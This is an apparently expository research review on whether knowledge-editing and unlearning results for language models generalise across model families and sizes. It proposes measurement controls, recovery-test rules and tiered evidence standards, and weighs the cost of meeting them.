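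| Models | Knowledge to forget | Forgetting in larger models | Retention in larger models |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 20M to 210M | Invented biographies | Better on questions, worse on biographies | – |
| Qwen2.5, 0.5B to 7B | TOFU authors | About the same | Higher |
| Qwen2.5, 0.5B to 3B | Real people | Worse | About the same |
| LLaVA-1.5, 7B and 13B | People in images | Worse | Higher |
| Qwen3-VL, 4B and 8B | People in images | Better | Lower |

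The effect of post-training may also depend on the model family. Hossain and colleagues found in 2026 that post-training was associated with slightly more resistance to tampering in Qwen 3 but slightly less in Llama 3.

### Size and editing

*Should We Really Edit Language Models?* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) compared six Pythia models with 160 million to 12 billion parameters. With up to 100 ROME edits, general ability declined more slowly in the larger models. With MEMIT, size made no apparent difference. But the MMLU scores for MEMIT were all between roughly 25% and 28%, and guessing gives 25%, so the scores had almost no room to fall and could not have shown an effect of size.

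Luo and colleagues made the broadest comparison of model sizes, using AlphaEdit. They conclude that small models change quickly after a few training examples but lose other knowledge, while large models need more examples and preserve more of it. The plot behind this conclusion covers only Llama 3. The table averages their editing scores for these models over four subjects and three levels of generality.

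| Llama 3 model | Edited topic, 1 example (%) | 10 examples (%) | 1,000 examples (%) | Other subjects, 1 example (%) | 1,000 examples (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 32.6 | 32.6 | 19.4 | 44.1 | 33.2 |
| 3B | 20.8 | 25.0 | 18.8 | 59.2 | 25.4 |
| 8B | 17.7 | 20.1 | 16.3 | 63.1 | 56.2 |
| 70B | 18.4 | 38.2 | 37.5 | 81.4 | 81.4 |

These results strongly support the finding about preservation. After 1,000 examples, the 3B model did no better than chance on other subjects, while the 70B model's performance had not dropped. The results don't support the finding about speed, because ten examples raised the 70B model's score on the edited topic by 20 points but didn't change the 1B model's score. The small model's early lead may only mean that it had learned the old fact less well and was guessing more often.

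The scores are all multiples of 1/24, so each appears to rest on only 24 questions, and a single answer moves a score by about 4 points. Averaging over twelve conditions reduces this noise, but the result for any one subject or level means little. For the Llama 3, Qwen 3 and QwQ models, the editing scores after 10,000 examples match those after 1,000 to two decimal places, so the extra examples add no evidence.

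In Qwen 3, preservation of performance on other subjects does not improve steadily with model size. In its worst condition, the 1.7B model lost about 14 points on those subjects, while the 14B model lost 35 and the 32B model lost about 1.

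## Standards for claims meant to hold across models

Adding models to a study does not help if the measurement is wrong for all of them. DoLa, for example, seemed to transfer to several model families largely because of the scoring fault that Da Silva and colleagues found. A claim about language models in general needs a sound measurement, enough models, and wording that matches what the researchers tested.

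The table lists nine requirements, each with a failure it would have exposed. Some requirements come from the literature, including the reporting rules in the 2026 survey of unlearning by Xu and colleagues. Those marked "Inferred" follow from the failure, not from a particular paper.

| Requirement | Failure it would have exposed | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Check the measurement on the unedited model | Phi-3 preferred the false answer 46% of the time before any editing | Xu and colleagues for unlearning, inferred for editing |
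| Score the model's own free output | Average efficacy fell from 96% to 39% | Yang and colleagues |
| Run negative controls | An optimised prompt raised WMDP accuracy in a model that had unlearned nothing | Xu and colleagues |
| Put a retain model through the same recovery test | Phi-1.5 improved on TOFU questions with nothing to recover | Dorna and colleagues, Xu and colleagues |
| Tune settings for each model, with an equal and reported budget | Function vectors often failed with settings borrowed from GPT-J | Dorna and colleagues for equal budgets, otherwise inferred |
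| Test several families, sizes and training seeds | AlphaEdit failed on Gemma 2 | Lanyon and colleagues for seeds, otherwise inferred |
| Report every model, including failures | AlphaEdit's 85% average hides two failures | Inferred |
| Have an outside group run the recovery tests | Developers found their tamper-resistant models tougher than outsiders did | Inferred |
| State the scope of the claim in a sentence | AlphaEdit's guarantee names no model | Xu and colleagues |

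Existing checklists partly address claims meant to hold across models. NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, requires authors to state whether their claims match their results and what kind of variation their error bars capture. A researcher who ran an unlearning method ten times on one trained model can answer both questions truthfully, but readers may still mistake the small error bars for evidence about other models.

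Research on data leakage in machine learning mostly concerns test data that ends up in the training set. Teacher forcing leaks the answer during the test itself, so keeping test data out of the training set doesn't prevent it. The broader problem is construct validity, a term from psychology for whether a test measures what it is supposed to.

### Controls for the measurement

An unedited model should rank the old answer above the new one. Researchers can also test the metric by stating the new fact in the prompt and then asking about it. Almost any model will repeat the fact, so a low score would mean that the metric cannot detect a successful edit.

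The EasyEdit toolkit already includes a method that works this way, called IKE. *EasyEdit* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reports that IKE scored 100% on ZsRE with Llama 2. On Phi-3, the program may have scored a stray space instead of the answer. If so, this check would probably have given about 50% again and exposed the fault before anyone made 2,000 edits.

A null result needs a similar check. *Published Unlearning Numbers Move Per Checkpoint* (2026), an audit of 263 released image classifiers, tested its analysis by shifting the measurements so that the true average was either 0 or 3 percentage points, while keeping their natural spread. The analysis recovered the true average every time. For one unlearning method, however, there were only three clusters of related checkpoints, and the analysis could not distinguish 3 points from 0, so failing to find an effect would not have been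 evidence that there was none. The same check would have helped in the comparison of Pythia models after MEMIT edits.

Researchers should also confirm that their intervention changed what they meant to change. *A Memorization Floor for LLM Refinement of Decompiled Code* (2026) describes an experiment that was supposed to remove information about how data flows through a program. All of it survived, but a full draft of the paper had already reported a result based on its removal. The paper recommends publishing every such result with a measure of how much information was removed.

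For editing and unlearning, the equivalent check is to report how far the weights moved and confirm that the evaluation ran on the changed model. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, this would have shown whether fine-tuning had erased AlphaEdit's edits in GPT-2 XL or the program had evaluated the wrong model.

The decompilation paper also corrected its chance level, which the researchers had first calculated from the wrong set of words, so an early draft reported real recovery as chance. On WMDP, researchers usually assume that a model without the knowledge would score 25%. They could instead measure that score by showing the model the four options without the question. If it scores 35%, the options contain clues, and 25% is the wrong target.

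### Two rules for recovery tests

Feng and colleagues propose two principles for testing unlearned models. Minimal information injection means that the test should add as little knowledge to the model as possible. Downstream task awareness means that the test should cover the ways in which people will use the model. As working rules, they could read:

1. Before the test, state how much information it may supply, and do not count that much as recovered knowledge.
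2. Test every answer format that users can reach, and publish the result for each one.

The first rule excludes some tests. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Soft Token Attacks Cannot Reliably Audit Unlearning in Large Language Models*, studied a test that adds "soft tokens" to the prompt. These are lists of numbers that an optimiser can adjust freely, so they need not match any real word. For each question, the researchers trained soft tokens until the model gave the target answer and counted how many were needed.

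On TOFU, Llama 2 needed about three soft tokens per answer in every condition. The average was 2.95 for the model trained on the invented authors, between 3.06 and 3.40 after seven kinds of unlearning, and 3.07 for the original model, which had never seen the authors. Because the test also produces the answers from a model that never learned them, it can't show that unlearning failed.

Chen and colleagues also made models produce random strings. A single soft token was enough for 150 characters, each drawn from 94 possibilities, which amounts to

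150 × log₂ 94 ≈ 983 bits

A prompt of 100 ordinary tokens can hold at most about 1,500 bits. A single soft token can carry a whole TOFU answer.

Feng and colleagues call the amount of information a test may supply its "injection budget". Where a retain model exists, that model's gain is a better budget than a count of bits, because it measures how much the model learned from the test.

For the second rule, they recommend a leakage matrix, a table with a row for each model and a column for each answer format. In the comparison by Fan and colleagues, NPO and RMU would have looked the same in the multiple-choice column and very different in the open-question column. Another column for incoherent replies would have shown how much of the difference came from damage to the model.

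The two rules can conflict. The second rule requires a retraining test for models that people can download, because they can retrain them. But retraining is also one of the tests most likely to teach the model something. Running the same test on a retain model lets researchers follow both rules.

### Settings, models and missing results

Dorna and colleagues gave each unlearning method 27 tuning trials, a reasonable precedent for an equal budget. They left privacy out of the tuning because measuring it requires a retain model. This restriction is realistic, since a developer who had a retain model would use it instead of unlearning. An equal number of trials still favours methods with few settings, because 27 trials can search two settings much more thoroughly than five. Papers should therefore report what the trials covered as well as how many there were.

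When researchers test a method on a new model, they should spend as much on tuning it there as they did on the original model. They should also choose the settings on different questions from those used for the final score, which the search for function vectors did not do. They should spend most of their remaining effort on testing new models rather than repeating runs on the same one.

Xu and colleagues have a useful rule for systems with several components, such as a model with a search index and a memory. The list of components stays fixed, so leaving out one that failed or wasn't tested cannot turn the result into a pass. They report both the share of the list that was tested and the share that passed. The same rule can apply to models. If a team lists ten models in advance, tests nine and succeeds on seven, it should report 90% tested and 70% passed, rather than 78% (seven of nine).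 MEND on Llama-3-8B, which Yang and colleagues had to leave out, would count as untested.

An outside group is most useful for recovery tests, because that is where a developer has the least reason to look hard for problems. The developer should give the group the weights and say whether the unlearning data consisted of questions or documents, since recovery is generally easier when the test uses the same format.

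### What shared toolkits can fix

Toolkits make some of these requirements much easier to meet. EasyEdit put ten editing methods behind one interface. OpenUnlearning, released by Dorna and colleagues, combined nine unlearning methods, 16 metrics and three benchmarks. Before OpenUnlearning, researchers used different formulas for NPO on TOFU and on MUSE, and RMU code existed only for WMDP. With shared code, a difference between two methods is less likely to come from their implementation. Yang and colleagues ran all six of their editors in EasyEdit, which helped them attribute the drop in efficacy to the scoring.

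But a shared toolkit also passes its flaws and default settings on to the papers that use it. EasyEdit originally scored edits with teacher forcing, which inflated the results of papers that relied on it. According to the project's change log, EasyEdit added the stricter evaluation by Yang and colleagues in March 2025 but kept the old one, so two papers can use the same toolkit and still report incompatible scores.

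The log also records that in November 2024 the developers fixed computational bugs affecting ROME and MEMIT. They updated the results in their own survey, and the numbers improved. Papers by other teams that had used the earlier code kept their old numbers unless those teams reran their experiments.

Scores reported under the same dataset name may not be comparable. The documentation for EasyEdit lists two specificity scores for ROME on Llama-2-7B, 99.6% and 53.7%, and labels both ZsRE. The lower score comes from a collection that reorganised several older datasets, so the test questions probably differ.

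Toolkits may also influence which models researchers choose. OpenUnlearning supported Llama, Zephyr and Phi models when its paper came out, but no Qwen or Gemma models. Adding a model family takes extra work, and a method may be most likely to fail on the families that take the most work to add.

Researchers can limit these problems by stating the exact toolkit version and reproducing one published result before starting on a new model. For a central finding, they could also implement the method's formula independently and compare its weight update with the toolkit's. In ROME's case, this would have exposed the mismatch between the two kinds of key.

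Old results are worth keeping even after someone finds a fault in them. In *Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations* (2026), a bug changed the numbers only modestly but reversed the central conclusion. The researchers kept the tables from before and after the fix, so readers can see that the bug caused the reversal.

### One claim at three levels of evidence

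Suppose a paper concludes that "method M removes hazardous knowledge" because M lowered one 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on WMDP's biosecurity questions from 64% to 30%. Depending on the evidence, the authors could defend one of these claims instead:

| Level | Claim | Approximate runs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | In model A, M lowers WMDP biosecurity accuracy from 64% to 30% and MMLU by no more than 2 points. Recovery is untested. | 33 |
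| 2 | In addition, four recovery tests raise WMDP accuracy in model A by no more than 5 points. On invented facts, they help the unlearned model no more than a retain model. | 109 |
| 3 | M meets the level 2 standard on all ten open-weight models tested, which come from six families and have 1 to 14 billion parameters. | 1,090 |

A run here means one round of unlearning, training or recovery testing. Scoring a finished model is extra but usually takes much less time.

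At level 1, the team uses 27 runs to tune M and three more, with different unlearning seeds, for the final result. In another three runs, it applies M to harmless text instead of the biology papers. If WMDP accuracy falls just as much, M is damaging the model generally rather than removing biology knowledge. The team scores answers to both multiple-choice and open questions, and checks that the replies are coherent.

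Level 2 adds 76 runs:

- An outside group applies four recovery tests to the three unlearned models and the original, which takes 16 runs. The tests are an optimised prompt, training on retain-set text, training on part of the forget set, and compression to 4 bits.
- Because WMDP has no retain model, the team teaches invented facts to three copies of model A and trains three others without them. This takes six runs, each with its own training seed.
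- It tunes M on the invented facts in 27 runs and applies it to the three copies that learned them in another three.
- The outside group puts these three unlearned models and the three retain models through the same four tests, for 24 runs.

The invented facts show how much the model learns from the tests themselves, but they are an imperfect substitute for its knowledge of virology. The model learned the invented facts in a short training run and virology from many documents during pretraining, so one may be easier to remove than the other.

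Researchers should set the pass limits before they see the results. Xu and colleagues recommend separate limits for remaining knowledge, lost ability and unintended changes, and the model must meet all of them under every test. A model then can't pass on a high average if one recovery test restores all the removed knowledge.

Level 3 repeats the whole procedure on ten models from six families. Four families contribute one model each, and two contribute three models of different sizes. Even if M succeeded on all ten, the 95% lower bound on its success rate would be only 74%, assuming the models were independent random samples. If models from the same family always behaved alike, there would be only six independent results and the bound would be 61%. The sentence in the table is therefore safer than "M works on open-weight models".

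If each run takes half an hour on one graphics processor, level 1 takes about 17 hours, level 2 takes 55 hours and level 3 takes 23 days. The team can save time by starting with the test that M is most likely to fail. Compression requires no training, and if it restores the knowledge in model A, the team can skip the other 1,000 runs.

### The case against stricter standards

Twenty-three days of computing is too much for some groups, and larger models would take far longer. Cutting the tuning trials from 27 to 9 and running the invented-facts experiment on only two of the ten models reduces level 3 from 1,090 runs to 394, but with fewer trials, a failure is more likely to be due to poor tuning. For TOFU, small groups can also start from the more than 450 trained models that Dorna and colleagues released.

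Several requirements need no further training and are cheap enough for every paper:

- scores for the unedited model
- scores for free output as well as any older metric
- a check with the new fact in the prompt, for editing, or with the question removed, for multiple-choice tests of unlearning
- a 4-bit compression test, for unlearning
- separate results for each model, including failures
- the toolkit version and the number of tuning trials
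- a sentence that states the scope of the claim

Testing on a second model family is often feasible too, at least for editing. Wang and colleagues measured 188 seconds for ten ROME edits on a 7-billion-parameter Llama model. At that rate, 1,000 edits take a little over five hours.

Stricter standards could also delay new ideas. ROME was useful even with a serious fault in its code, because other researchers could test, repair and extend it. A promising method shouldn't have to wait for tests on ten models, and it doesn't if the authors make a level 1 claim. But reviewers tend to prefer general conclusions, so an author who limits a claim to "in Zephyr-7B" may be at a disadvantage when others don't do the same. Conferences could remove this disadvantage by requiring every paper to include a sentence stating its scope.

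Another objection is that researchers will tune their methods to any fixed standard. If every paper used the same ten models, researchers would adjust their methods until they worked on all ten, and the success rate would be a poor guide to how they would do on an eleventh. Something like this has already happened with MQuAKE, where many methods exploited quirks of the dataset. One remedy is to fix the method and its tuning procedure first, then let an outside group pick the last few test models, preferably including some released after the method was fixed.

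Recovery tests need controls before they become required, because a stricter test is not always better. Even a perfectly unlearned model would fail the soft-token test, and a test that every method fails can't distinguish good methods from bad ones.

Finally, many people need only a claim about one model. A company that wants to correct facts in its own model doesn't need results from nine others, so testing that one model ten times is sensible. It must still repeat the tests whenever it updates the model, because further training may change how well an editing method works, as it may have done for MEMIT in DeepSeek's version of Llama 3.1 8B.
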